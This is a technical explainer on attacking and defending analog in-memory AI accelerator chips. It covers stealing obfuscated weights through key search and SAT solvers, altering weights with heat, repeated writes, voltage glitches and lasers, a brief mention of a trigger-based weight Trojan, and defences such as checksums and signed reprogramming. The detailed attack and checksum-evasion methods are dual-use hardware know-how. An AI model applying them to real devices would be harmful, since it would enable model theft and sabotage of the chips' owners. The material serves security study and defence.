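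Even without a working chip, the thief can check a guessed key against a handful of labelled images. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy recovered gradually as more positions in the guessed key matched the real one, and that a key with 64 of 128 positions correct damaged the network too little to count as secure. They considered this acceptable because a random key almost never has so many correct positions. Their upper limit on the probability works out at 1/64!, or about 10^−89. But instead of guessing at random, a thief could start from any order, swap two rows, keep the swap if the network's answers improved, and repeat. Each step has 8,128 possible swaps, which a single GPU could test quickly for a small network. The search might get stuck, and nobody appears to have tried it on DualSecure.

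### Solving for the key

The thief can usually see only the outputs of the whole chip, not the column outputs of a protected layer. Techniques for attacking logic locking, another area of hardware security, can work from this kind of indirect evidence. In logic locking, chip designers hide a circuit's function by adding gates that work correctly only with a secret key. In 2015 researchers found a general attack on it that uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of 0 and 1 that satisfy a list of logical conditions. According to *A Neural Network-based SAT-Resilient Obfuscation Towards Enhanced Logic Locking* (2022), the attack broke six of the best locking methods of the time within seconds.

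The attacker needs a description of the locked circuit and a working chip with the correct key inside. As *UNTANGLE* (2021) explains, the solver first searches for an input on which at least two of the remaining keys would give different outputs. The attacker feeds this input to the working chip, records the output, and discards all keys that would give a different one. The process repeats until all remaining keys give the same output for every input.

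The four-cell array has only two possible row orders, so one well-chosen input is enough to tell them apart. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V, one order would produce 12 and 10 µA and the other 9 and 17 µA, so the chip's output eliminates one of them. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.1 V would not distinguish them, because both orders would produce 7 and 9 µA. In a larger array, a single output can eliminate an enormous number of keys without the solver having to list them.

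In *CiMSAT*, Jianfeng Wang, Huazhong Yang, Shuwen Deng and Xueqing Li used SAT analysis to attack the defences of in-memory computing chips. They presented the paper at the CCS computer security conference in 2024, according to the publication list on Tsinghua University's *Shuwen Deng* page.

In an in-memory chip, the circuit description has to include the scrambled contents of the cells and the way the key acts on them. The thief therefore needs to read out the cells, which is the attack weight hiding is meant to protect against, and also needs a working chip that accepts chosen inputs. Someone who buys two copies of a product can take one apart and keep the other running. With a PUF, each chip has its own key, so the thief has to read the cells and run the queries on the same chip. This is harder if the readout destroys the chip, unless the thief first runs and records enough queries.

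The attack is less certain to work on analog hardware than on digital hardware. Its standard form treats every output as exact, so a column that reads one level too high could cause the solver to discard the correct key. An attacker can still get around this noise, though more slowly, by repeating each input and averaging the outputs, or by accepting a key whose predictions are within one level of the measured outputs.

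Schemes that resist SAT solvers exist for ordinary circuits, but they are poorly suited to hiding weights. *UNTANGLE* describes one family in which each round of the attack eliminates only one wrong key, so the attack would need an astronomical number of rounds. However, a wrong key gives the right output for nearly every input, so a stolen network would still be useful without the right key. A second family hides the routing of signals, much as row shuffling does. Its many equivalent arrangements slow the solver down, but other attacks can simplify the problem by removing this symmetry.

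### What newer schemes do about it

The most direct evidence on the schemes published since 2024 is unfavourable. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) recovered the PUF key, and with it the secret weights and thresholds, from an earlier column-swapping scheme by Rajendran and others. Good manufacturing randomness did not protect the key, because the way the network used it revealed it. The attack targets swapping alone, so it does not show how well the newer combinations of swaps and sign flips would resist attack.

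Rajendran and colleagues support those combinations by showing that accuracy collapses without the key. Their test covers only a thief who runs the scrambled weights without trying to unscramble them. Rahman and Burleson rely on the number of keys and tested no attack. RePACK's figure is also a count. Sorrentino and colleagues make the related complaint that studies of memory devices often report variability or robustness without specifying what the attacker knows, can reach or wants.

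*A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference* (2025) describes a design that uses ferroelectric memory and adds less than 3% to the area. It withstood every attack its designers tried, but that result covers only those attacks, and outsiders haven't yet published their own attempts to break it.

Another approach is to put a proven cipher on the chip. *A Monolithic Reconfigurable RRAM CIM Array* combines PRESENT, a standardised lightweight cipher, with a PUF, a random-number generator and ordinary in-memory computing in one resistive-memory design. Such a cipher can protect stored weights and data moving in and out, but it can't protect the weights while the array is computing with them.

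A SAT solver searches for 0s and 1s, but the analog secrets in the Peking University chip and the flash network are transistor conductances, which vary continuously. As far as is known, nobody has tried a SAT attack on either design. A thief who holds the original chip may not need one. Chen and colleagues report that their chip programs each cell by measuring the weight with the keys and the transistor already in effect, then adjusting the cell until the result matches the intended value. The same measurement on a finished chip, with its keys loaded, would return the true weight.

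In every scheme that corrects its scrambling inside the chip, once the key is in place, an attacker can recover the original conductances by driving one input at a time and reading the columns, just as on an unprotected chip. Weight hiding works best against a thief who has only the contents of the cells, for instance from a microscope or a chip that no longer runs. Against someone who controls a working chip, the protection depends on keeping the raw column readings out of reach.

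## Changing weights and results after the chip is deployed

Someone who controls a working chip can also alter its model, either through the circuits that load the model into the array or through several kinds of physical disturbance that affect the cells without using those circuits. If an attacker lowers the 80 µS cell in the four-cell example to 20 µS, column 2 carries 4 µA instead of 10 µA. Nothing raises an error, because 4 µA is as valid an output as 10 µA.

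The effect on the network depends on what the column is for. If the two columns form a pair, the change turns the weight −60 into 0, and the pair's output rises from 2 µA to 8 µA. But when row 2 receives no voltage, column 2 carries the same 2 µA as before, so a test that leaves row 2 idle does not detect the change.

Restarting the device doesn't restore the weight either. In resistive memory, the lower conductance comes from a thinner or broken path through the oxide, which stays that way without power. The array holds the chip's only working copy of the weight, and a normal start-up doesn't rewrite it. A volatile array reloads its weights at each start-up, so a restart removes any changes to its cells. To make a lasting change on a card like the EN100, an attacker would have to alter the model file in the host's storage, and the card would then load the altered weights at every start-up.

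### Writing through the programming interface

An owner who wants to update the model needs the chip's weight-loading circuits to keep working after the sale. An attacker who gains control of them can set a cell's target conductance to 20 µS instead of 80 µS. Write-verify doesn't prevent this, because it checks the cell's conductance against the altered target.

Programming a flash cell adds electrons to that cell alone and lowers its current, while erasing removes electrons from a whole block of cells at once. An attacker can therefore lower one conductance in place, but has to erase and rewrite the block to raise one. Paired columns largely remove this obstacle, because the attacker can increase the weight that the example stores as 50 − 10 by lowering the 10.

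A manufacturer can lock the interface, but an attacker may be able to break the lock by causing a fault. Tisha and Guin describe two fault attacks on ordinary embedded flash. Skorobogatov used an infrared laser to flip bits and get past the memory's protection. Schink and others used timed voltage disturbances during start-up to stop the chip from erasing protected data. Nobody appears to have tried either attack on an analog AI chip.

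The attacker may need to change only a few weights. Sorrentino and colleagues discuss an attack on conventional networks, the Targeted Bit Trojan, which alters a small number of weight bits so that the network misclassifies any input containing a hidden trigger but handles other inputs normally. This should also work on an analog array if the attacker can read the weights, work out which to change, and write the new values. The owner's usual accuracy tests would miss the change because they don't include the trigger.

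### Repeated writes to nearby cells

*NeuroHammer* (Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues, 2021) proposes an attack on resistive memory that resembles Rowhammer but works through heat. Writing to a cell drives a strong current through its conducting path and warms it, and some of the heat spreads to its neighbours. In an array without transistors, the circuit also applies half the write voltage to unused wires to suppress sneak currents, so cells that share a wire with the written cell receive half the voltage that would switch them. This has almost no effect on a cool cell, but the ions that form the conducting path move exponentially faster as the oxide warms, and after enough pulses the neighbour switches.

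The researchers simulated a five-by-five array and repeatedly wrote to the middle cell. Longer pulses, closer spacing and higher ambient temperatures all reduced the number of pulses needed to flip a neighbour. Sorrentino and colleagues report the attack's best-known figure, a 70% bit-flip rate in targeted cells after fewer than 10,000 accesses, but caution that the result depends heavily on the cells' geometry and materials. Tisha and Guin write that the effect also appeared in hardware prototypes, but the 2021 paper contains only simulations and leaves tests on physical arrays to future work.

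Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues (2025), in *It's Getting Hot in Here*, extended the simulations to arrays with a transistor at every cell and found that the attack still worked. The group's separate 2024 follow-up, *NVM-Flip*, simulated a whole computer with non-volatile cache and main memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *NeuroHammer Attacks on ReRAM-Based Memories* reports that a single flipped bit in the cache leaked the secret key of RSA, a common method for digital signatures. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, causing a fault in memory took more than 40,000 writes, and the attacker's data had to lie next to the victim's. This work concerns memory that stores data for a processor, and the group did not test the attack's effect on a neural network.

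Joardar and Chakrabarty's *Attacking ReRAM-based Architectures using Repeated Writes* describes a related attack, WriteHammer, that relies mainly on the half voltage. The circuit applies this voltage to every row, so an affected cell does not have to be next to the one that the attacker writes to. In a simulated 128 × 128 array without transistors, 4 milliseconds of continuous writing changed the resistance of the cell under attack by only 0.15% at room temperature, but raised it by 6.7% at 75 °C and by 30% at 100 °C.

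The starting state mattered even more than the temperature. At 75 °C, a cell that started in its most conductive state ended with about 3.5 times its original resistance. The same change would reduce the example's 80 µS cell to 23 µS. Pulses of the opposite polarity most affect the least conductive cells.

Joardar and Chakrabarty doubt that NeuroHammer, which uses heat to flip bits, is practical because they say it requires more than 100 °C. However, Staudigl and colleagues obtained bit flips in simulations at an ambient temperature of 27 °C. Joardar and Chakrabarty also tested for interference between rows by varying the rows' electrical capacitance, which wouldn't reveal a heat-based attack. Measurements on a dense physical array could settle the disagreement, but nobody appears to have published any.

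Both attacks need write access. Normal inference only reads the cells, which takes a much lower voltage (0.5 V instead of 2 V in the WriteHammer simulations) and doesn't involve the half voltage. On a chip with a single user, anyone who can write to the neighbouring cells can usually write to the target directly. Hammering would be more useful where the attacker is allowed to write to only part of the array, for example on a shared chip or on one that keeps learning from its user's data.

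### Heat from another user's model

On a shared chip, an attacker may be able to change a victim's weights with heat, without writing anything near them. In *PHANTOM*, Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues (2026) simulated a resistive-memory accelerator that runs models for several customers on separate tiles. A cell's power use equals its conductance times the square of the voltage across it, so a customer can heat the surrounding tiles by loading large weights and feeding in large inputs. The heat lowers the conductance of the neighbours' high-conductance cells.

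In the most severe configuration on a flat chip, the attacker controlled 80% of the tiles and chose both weights and inputs.

| Victim's image classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.1% | 54.6% |
| DenseNet40 | 86.9% | 17.8% |
| VGG8 | 85.9% | 81.6% |

The attack damaged VGG8 least because it ran on a smaller chip, where the attacker had fewer tiles to heat. Across all three models, the damage became significant once the attacker controlled at least half of the tiles.

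The simulation probably overstates these losses. It assumes that the high conductance falls by half between 27 °C and 127 °C and the low conductance stays the same. When the researchers measured cells on a fabricated chip over this range, the high conductance fell from 190 to 150 nanosiemens, or 21%, and the low conductance rose from 15 to 20. They describe this as close agreement because the ratio between the two fell by 40%, compared with 50% in the simulation. But the high-conductance cells contribute most of the current, and their conductance fell less than half as much as the simulation assumes.

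A rise of 50 degrees would lower the conductance of the example's 80 µS cell to about 60 µS under the simulation's assumption, or about 72 µS at the measured rate. The simulation also ties conductance to the chip's temperature at that moment, so the weights recover once the chip cools. Nobody seems to rent out analog chips in this way yet, and the M1 and the MLX chips target devices that usually have one owner.

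### A brief drop in the supply voltage

Sapui reports the best experimental evidence for a persistent fault, although it concerns encryption keys, not network weights. The target was a commercial magnetic memory chip that held AES round keys, which the cipher derives from its main key for each stage of encryption. The chip switches a magnetic cell by passing a current through it for a short time. If the supply voltage drops during that time, the cell can stay in its old state.

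Sapui lowered the memory's supply voltage for tens of nanoseconds while the chip was writing. Of 50 successful fault campaigns, 42 left a lasting error. The wrong byte stayed the same across 100 consecutive reads, persisted through at least five power cycles, and disappeared only when the chip rewrote it without interference. Most of these faults changed one to three bits in a single byte. At the most sensitive moment, the fault probability was 55–70% for writes that should have changed a 0 to a 1, and 20–35% for writes that should have changed a 1 to a 0.

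The attack on AES was much easier because the fault persisted. One successful fault affected every later encryption, whereas a fault in volatile memory disappears and the attacker has to cause it again each time. 12 to 17 pairs of correct and faulty outputs were enough to recover the whole key.

Sapui argues that the same kind of fault could permanently change a network whose weights are in magnetic memory. If a device keeps the key to its encrypted model there, an attacker could also recover the key and decrypt the model. The experiment recovered a key, which supports the claim about keys quite directly, but it did not test two obstacles to changing weights.

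An inference chip rarely writes its weights, so the attacker would have to be present during an update or be able to trigger one. In an analog array, write-verify would usually correct the missed write, so the attacker would have to disturb the reading as well. If the ADC read 25% too high while the chip was programming the 80 µS cell, the loop would stop at 64 µS.

A voltage disturbance can also change a result without changing any weight. Suppose the reference currents in the example's ADC fall by a fifth. Each step then covers 0.8 µA instead of 1 µA, so the ADC reads the 12 µA from column 1 as 15. The error disappears when the voltage recovers. Sorrentino and colleagues describe work by Nagarajan and others in which controlled voltage disturbances altered the firing of neurons in spiking networks and sharply reduced accuracy at recognising digits. Sapui developed a voltage attack that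 causes misclassifications the attacker chooses, but it targets a digital classifier running on a programmable chip.

### Light and magnetic fields

A laser can disturb a small area of the chip by freeing electric charges in the silicon, which flow as a brief extra current. *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) simulates the effect of such currents on a resistive array with 256 rows, 128 columns and a transistor at each cell.

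Injecting weak currents could reveal the weights. A current of 10 µA changed the column's output by 2.29 µA if the affected cell had a resistance of 5 kΩ (200 µS), but by only 0.68 µA if it had 20 kΩ (50 µS). Several such measurements were enough to estimate the resistance of a 17 kΩ cell to within 0.35%. The attacker needs to read the raw column currents but doesn't need to control the array's inputs, so shuffling the rows wouldn't prevent this.

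Stronger currents changed the cell itself. At 1.2 mA, its simulated resistance rose from 138 to 336 Ω and stayed there. The same proportional change would reduce the 80 µS cell's conductance to about 33 µS. However, a 138 Ω cell conducts at least 36 times as well as the cells in the readout simulation, so the result doesn't show how much current would alter them.

Rahman and Burleson assume a beam 1 to 50 micrometres wide, which covers several cells, and say that an attacker can't realistically single out one memristor. But their simulations inject the current at individual cells. A real beam would probably weaken the weights in a group of neighbouring cells. The attacker would also have to open the package to use it.

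In experiments, lasers have caused faults in real memory. Tisha and Guin describe how Petryk and others flipped bits in resistive cells, and how Viera and others caused permanent faults in flash with repeated pulses. They also cite tests of resistive memory by Kumar and others, in which cells in the high-resistance state were much more prone to temporary faults than conductive ones.

Magnetic fields are mainly a threat to magnetic memory. According to the same survey, researchers flipped bits in commercial chips with strong external fields, and a 2024 study found that moderate fields could corrupt data in a 40-nanometre design. A magnet can act through a closed package, but its field covers a large area, so it is better suited to damaging a model than to changing specific weights.

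| Cell type | What can disturb it | Evidence | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Laser; repeated writes in dense storage chips | Experiments on ordinary flash | Altered cells stay altered |
| RRAM | Laser, heat, repeated writes nearby | Experiments for laser and heat; simulations for repeated writes | Altered cells stay altered; simple heating may wear off |
| PCM | Heat | Studies of accuracy at different temperatures | Altered cells stay altered |
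| MRAM | Magnetic fields, voltage drops during writing, laser heating | Experiments on real chips | Altered cells stay altered |
| FeFET and other ferroelectric memory | Electric fields, heat | Mostly reasoning from the physics | Altered cells stay altered |
| SRAM | Voltage drops, laser | Long-established attacks on digital chips | Reloading restores the weights |

Gaps in the evidence don't show that a type of memory is safe. Tisha and Guin point out that researchers may not have studied it.

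### Why tampering can look like ageing

An owner who notices worse results will probably blame drift or poor calibration, but the size of a change can sometimes reveal tampering. With the drift values used earlier for phase-change memory, an 80 µS cell would fall to 53 µS in a day and to 48 µS in about eight days, but would take some 870,000 years to reach 20 µS. An attack that lowers the cell to 48 µS is therefore much harder to detect than one that lowers it to 20 µS.

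Drift also affects the whole array, so a phase-change cell that has lost three quarters of its conductance stands out if its neighbours have each lost about a third. In resistive memory, programming errors scatter in both directions, so a single odd value is weaker evidence of tampering. In either case, the owner has to read the cells individually and compare them with a trusted record, because normal use shows only the chip's answers.

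Routine recalibration can spread the error to inputs that the attacker's change had not affected. Suppose the owner recalibrates column 2 with inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V, measures 4 µA instead of 10 µA, and multiplies the column's results by 2.5. Those inputs now give the right result, but when row 2 is idle, the column still carries the correct 2 µA and the chip reports 5 µA.

### Random errors and chosen errors

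Designers usually test how imperfect cells affect a network by adding random errors to the weights and measuring the average accuracy over many trials. This is a reasonable way to predict the effects of manufacturing variation, but it gives little information about the damage an attacker could do, because an attacker can choose errors that reinforce each other.

If each of the 128 cells in a column is driven at 0.2 V and is off by 2 µS, each error adds or removes 0.4 µA. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about √128 × 0.4, or 4.5 µA. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is 128 × 0.4, or 51 µA. The chance that random errors all raise the current is 1 in 2^128, so no practical number of random trials would find this case.

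*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises work that used an optimisation method to search for the most harmful combination of weight errors in whole networks, while keeping every error within the limits that write-verify enforces. The worst combinations drove the error rate towards 100% on representative networks, which is worse than guessing. Random testing missed these failures by a wide margin, even after 100,000 trials, when the averages seemed to have settled. Methods that improved average accuracy often improved worst-case accuracy surprisingly little.

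The work is about reliability, and nobody appears to have turned it into an attack on a chip. An attacker would need to know the weights, control the programming of very many cells, and set those cells more precisely than the owner did. Every cell would still pass a check against its intended value, because each error would be within the tolerance. Small random variations after programming wouldn't undo the damage, since they mostly cancel.

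Some remedies for variation also assume that the errors are random. Qin and colleagues consider the very worst cases too rare to design for, so they propose a measure that ignores, for example, the worst 1% of outcomes, and a training method that improves results on that measure. An attacker would aim for the outcomes it ignores. Their SWIM method saves time by running write-verify only on the weights whose errors do the most harm, but many small, coordinated errors among the unverified weights might still add up.

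Larger changes to a few well-chosen cells would be simpler to make. An attacker could choose the cells with a genetic search like the one SNNGX uses to decide which weights to encrypt, but would need a copy of the model and some suitable test data. Changing the same number of cells at random would probably have little effect.

### Analog noise as protection

Some researchers have suggested that the noise in analog chips makes them harder to attack. There is good evidence for this, but it concerns crafted inputs, such as an image with small changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. An attacker typically makes such an image by working out how each change would affect the network's answer. On a noisy chip, the real weights differ from those the attacker assumed and the results vary from run to run, so a finely adjusted image may fail to fool the classifier.

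In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) ran an image classifier on a real phase-change chip and attacked it with three methods for altering images, one of which changes a single pixel. All three succeeded less often on the chip than on the software and digital versions of the network. Attacks by someone with full access to the chip were also less effective than attacks on a system without noise. Simulations of a much larger language network showed a similar benefit.

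The protection depended on the source and size of the noise. Noise added to the column outputs protected the network better than noise in the weights that reduced accuracy by the same amount. It made no difference whether the noise changed with every calculation or stayed fixed after programming. The noise also lowered the chip's accuracy to 84.3%, about four percentage points below that of the software version.

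Lammie and colleagues studied only crafted inputs, and their explanation doesn't apply to altered weights, because someone who rewrites a cell doesn't have to predict how the chip will respond to a subtle change in an image. After the 80 µS cell is changed to 20 µS, noise makes the current in column 2 fluctuate around 4 µA instead of 10 µA. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise but doesn't correct this error.

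Training a network to tolerate noise probably helps against accidental damage and against attacks that hit cells at random, such as those using a badly aimed laser. It should also raise the number of cells an attacker has to change. But Qin and colleagues' results show that a network's tolerance of random errors is a poor guide to how it handles errors chosen by an attacker. Noise also uses up some of the network's margin for error, so a chip that has already lost four points of accuracy to its own imperfections may need less tampering to fail.

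## Detecting and repairing altered weights

The owner of a digital system can detect an altered model with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from all the stored bits. Changing a single bit produces a completely different fingerprint, so the owner only has to compare the current fingerprint with a saved original. This doesn't work directly on an analog array, because a cell's reading varies slightly from one time to the next. The 80 µS cell in the four-cell example might read 79.6 µS now and 80.7 µS an hour later, and the hashes of those two values would be completely different even if nobody has tampered with the cell.

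Rounding removes most of the difference. If the designer uses only levels 10 µS apart, both readings round to 80 and give the same hash. But a single cell that rounds the wrong way changes the hash of the whole model. If one reading in a million did so, a pass over 80 million cells would contain about 80 wrong levels, and the fingerprint would practically never match. A workable check must therefore accept small deviations, which lets an attacker make changes small enough to pass. For example, lowering the 80 µS cell to 76 µS leaves its rounded value unchanged.

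Small deviations in the weights can do serious harm if an attacker chooses them to reinforce each other. Yan, Hu and Shi (2023), in *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, found that in the worst case, deviations of at most 0.03 per weight reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 95.14% to zero, while the worst random combination of deviations left it at 88.77%. The owner may not be able to detect the problem from the network's confidence scores. In a smaller network that reads handwritten digits, the wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.90 out of 1.

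### A checksum made of currents

An array can check its own arithmetic with one extra column, in which each cell holds the sum of the weights in its row. By the rules of addition, this column's current has to equal the total of the other columns' currents. In the four-cell example the checksum cells hold 60 and 100 µS. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V give 22 µA in the checksum column, which equals 12 + 10. After an attacker lowers the 80 µS cell to 20 µS, the outputs are 12 and 4 µA and add up to 16, so the change shows. (The example's ADC stops at 15 µA, so the checksum column needs a wider range or several cells per sum.)

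The alteration still stays hidden while row 2 is idle, but then the answer is correct too.

This check also needs a tolerance. With 128 columns and an ADC that reads in 1 µA steps, rounding errors typically add up to about 3 µA. A designer who wanted few false alarms might accept gaps of up to 10 µA, so the check would miss the 6 µA gap in the example. Checking smaller groups of columns makes smaller gaps detectable but requires more checksum cells.

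One checksum reveals an error but not which column it is in. In *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations*, Parrini, Soliman and colleagues (2024) add a second checksum across several arrays that receive the same inputs. Suppose array A is the altered four-cell array and array B should output 5 and 9 µA.

| Current (µA) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
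| Array A | 12 | 4 | 16 | 22 |
| Array B | 5 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | | |
| Checksum | 17 | 19 | | |

Array A and column 2 are both 6 µA short, so the wrong result must be the one from column 2 of array A, and adding 6 µA restores it to 10 µA. The method can also correct several wrong columns in one array, or the same column in several arrays. If the errors are spread over several arrays and several columns, the chip repeats the calculation, which may produce fewer errors.

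Parrini and colleagues, most of whom work at the engineering company Bosch, are concerned with safety. They simulated image classifiers with 4-bit weights and random errors in the column outputs, using error models for ferroelectric and resistive cells. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-20, as a share of its accuracy without errors.

| Protection | FeFET | RRAM |
|---|---|---|
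| None | 12.5% | 64.1% |
| Three copies and a majority vote | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| Checksums on the 2 most significant bits | 67.6% | 73.7% |
| Checksums on the 3 most significant bits | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Checksums on all 4 bits | 98.8% | 95.8% |

Voting did badly on FeFET, presumably because errors were so common that two copies were often wrong at once. It also takes 200% more cells. Three-bit checksums take 78–162% more, depending on how many arrays share them. With 12 arrays per group, they added less than 40% to the running time on FeFET and less than 75% on RRAM. *Neural in-memory checksums* (Parrini, Soliman and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that recovers more than 95% of the original accuracy with less than 30% extra running time. Its area is below 40%, probably again measured against voting.

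These simulations used temporary errors, which repeating a calculation can correct, but an altered weight gives the same wrong current every time. The chip could keep correcting the error from a single altered cell indefinitely, with little delay, but an attacker who changed several columns in several arrays could make it repeat calculations without ever getting a consistent result.

Other designers have adapted the error-correcting codes used in ordinary memory. These codes add check bits to each stored word and test them when the processor reads it, but a crossbar reads only the sum of many cells on a column. *CIM-SECDED* describes a 40-nanometre resistive-memory macro with a code that works on these sums for any number of active rows. The code corrects one error, detects two, and lowers the bit error rate by a factor of up to 69. *Improving compute in-memory ECC reliability with successive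 correction* describes a related design that corrects up to three errors, using 29.1% more area and 26.3% more power. *Non-Binary LDPC Arithmetic Error Correction For Processing-in-Memory* (2025) reports a prototype resistive chip with a longer code built in. The hardware evidence for correcting accidental errors is therefore fairly good.

### When the attacker knows about the check

All these checks assume that errors are accidental. An accident that lowers the 80 µS cell is very unlikely to lower the corresponding checksum cell by the same amount, but an attacker can lower both. If the attacker lowers the checksum cell from 100 µS to 40 µS, the checksum column carries 16 µA, the outputs also add up to 16 µA, and the check passes.

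The attacker can also evade the checksum without altering the checksum column. Lowering the 80 µS cell to 60 µS and raising the 20 µS cell beside it to 40 µS keeps the row sum at 100 µS. The outputs become 14 and 8 µA, which still add up to 22 µA. Parrini and colleagues' second checksum would detect this change, but the attacker can alter that checksum too.

Automatic correction gives the attacker another target. If the weights are intact and the attacker lowers only the two checksums that meet at array A's second column, each by 6 µA, the chip will treat the correct 10 µA as 6 µA too high and change it to 4 µA. Parrini and colleagues recognise that matching errors in both checksum blocks can cause a wrong correction, and add a parity column to catch some of them, but an attacker could rewrite that column's cells too.

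Digital systems address this by making the check depend on a secret. Suppose the owner multiplies column 1 by 3 and column 2 by 1 before adding, and keeps these multipliers secret. The checksum values become 160 and 140 µS, and the expected total is 46 µA (3 × 12 + 10). Someone who alters a weight no longer knows how much to change the checksum. But if the checksum cells sit in the array, an attacker who can read it can solve 50*a* + 10*b* = 160 and 20*a* + 80*b* = 140 to find the multipliers, *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.

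The checksum values have to stay in protected digital storage, and digital logic has to compute the expected total. The check adds little computation for a large array. A 128 × 128 array does 16,384 multiplications, while the check needs about 256.

*Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025) uses this principle for exact arithmetic. For each input $j$ it calculates a tag

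$$Tag_j = \Big(\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} P_{i,j}\, s^{m-i}\Big) \bmod q,$$

where $P_{i,j}$ is the weight linking input $j$ to output $i$, $m$ is the number of outputs, $s$ is a secret and $q$ is a large prime number. The system encrypts the stored tags, and at run time it decrypts them, multiplies them by the inputs and compares the total with the same sum taken over the outputs. An attacker who doesn't know $s$ has a chance of at most about $m/q$ of getting a false result accepted.

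Taking the remainder after division by $q$ makes this check hard to use on analog hardware. If an ADC reads 13 instead of 12, the total changes by a power of $s$, and the remainder can then be almost any number below $q$. No tolerance can therefore separate a harmless rounding error from tampering. An analog version would have to use small ordinary multipliers and accept small mismatches, which would again let an attacker make some changes undetected.

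Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, use a secret key to protect digital weight memory. Their scheme hides check bits for a network's most sensitive layers in the lowest bits of its other weights, and only the key makes them readable. The key also decides which weights share check bits, so an attacker who targets a cluster of important weights can't easily overload one group. In their tests, 500 targeted bit flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, and the scheme restored it to 94.9%. The checker adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator. They tested only errors in the protected layers, but an attacker with full write access could also alter the hidden check bits.

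SANAI checks the weights as they travel from memory to the processor. *SILK* (2026) addresses authentication for language models with low-precision weights. Checking weights as they load would suit a card like the EN100, which loads its model from outside. In a non-volatile array, the weights stay in place during normal use, and noise would obscure check bits stored in the lowest digits of an analog value. Rahman and Burleson put a key into an analog crossbar, but it scrambles the rows to protect against theft and doesn't reveal altered cells.

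### Inputs with known answers

An owner who can't reach the column outputs can still run test inputs and compare the final answers with the correct ones. A test input can reveal a change only if it applies a voltage to the altered cell. In the example, 0.1 V on both rows gives column currents of 7 and 3 µA instead of 7 and 9 µA. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (2019) proposes that the vendor select inputs from the training set and construct others so that a change to almost any weight affects the output. The customer needs only the inputs and their correct answers.

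*One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (2023) describes a test for memristor arrays that needs no training data and uses a single input, compared with 16 to 64 in an earlier method. The test is short enough that a device could run it many times a day.

Tests like these would quickly expose the worst-case combinations that Yan and colleagues found, since a network that gets every answer wrong fails any test. They are much weaker against an attacker who wants the network to keep working. The Targeted Bit Trojan, for example, passes any test that lacks its hidden trigger. An attacker who knows the test inputs can also adjust other weights until the network gives the expected answers. Keeping the inputs secret helps until the device runs them while the attacker has it.

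### Comparing the cells with a reference copy

The most thorough check is to read every cell and compare it with a trusted record. Eighty million cells fill about 4,900 arrays of 128 rows and 128 columns, and reading the arrays one after another at the speed Huang and colleagues simulated would take about a tenth of a second. Precise readings need averaging and a finer ADC, but a check at every start-up still looks feasible.

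The comparison should cover groups of cells as well as single cells, because errors in the same direction add up even when every cell passes. The distribution of the deviations can also indicate tampering. In the digit-reading network that Yan and colleagues simulated, about 65% of the weights were either unchanged or at the deviation limit, while ordinary programming errors mostly fall in between. An attacker could imitate the ordinary distribution but would do less damage. For phase-change memory, the owner also has to allow for expected drift before the comparison.

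The record is a second copy of the model, so it is also a target for theft. The owner can encrypt it, but encryption alone does not stop tampering. *Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights into small accelerators, calls this a critical gap in its own protection. Its cipher, AES in counter mode, combines the data with a secret stream of bits using XOR, so flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit after decryption. If a record encrypted this way lists the 80 µS cell as level 8 (1000 in binary), an attacker can change it to 0000 without knowing the key.

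*Tessera* suggests adding an authentication tag, a keyed fingerprint, to each block of weights. The tags would form a tree, with only the topmost value kept in a secure part of the chip to save protected memory. A mismatch would stop the weights from loading.

An interface that reads out cells for comparison also gives an attacker the access needed to steal the weights. To protect against both tampering and theft, a designer has to make the comparison inside the chip and output only whether the weights match.

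### Guarding the moment of writing

The owner can also try to prevent a bad write. Sapui used brief voltage drops to corrupt keys in a magnetic memory chip, then proposed several defences. Sapui argued that these also apply to stored weights, but gave no test results for them.

One defence is a small circuit that monitors the memory's supply voltage and blocks writes until the voltage has been steady for a set time. In the experiment, however, the most effective voltage drops came about 120 nanoseconds after the write command. A circuit that checks the voltage only before a write could miss them, so it would also have to monitor the voltage during the write and mark the write as failed if the voltage dropped.

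Sapui also suggests shifting the start of each write by a random amount of up to 80–100 nanoseconds in either direction, so that a drop at a fixed time is likely to miss the 40–60 nanosecond vulnerable moment. If all delays are equally likely, the drop would still hit that moment in roughly 20–38% of writes, so Sapui's expectation that it would almost always miss seems too optimistic. The attacker can also try again at the next write.

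For keys, Sapui recommends storing two copies (one masked with a random value), adding an error-detecting code, and reading everything back before use. A chip could also store a second copy of a network's weights, but this doubles the number of cells. If one array outputs 12 and 10 µA and its copy outputs 12 and 4 µA, the chip can detect an error but can't determine which array is correct. Masking the copy with XOR doesn't work for cells that have to compute. None of these measures stops an attacker who writes false values through the normal programming circuits at a steady voltage.

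### Rewriting from a signed copy

The simplest repair is to reprogram the weights from a trusted file, using a digital signature to verify that the file is genuine. The manufacturer signs the file with a private key that it never puts in any product, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who takes the chip apart finds only the public key, which can't produce signatures. A version number in the signed file keeps an attacker from reinstalling an old model with a known weakness.

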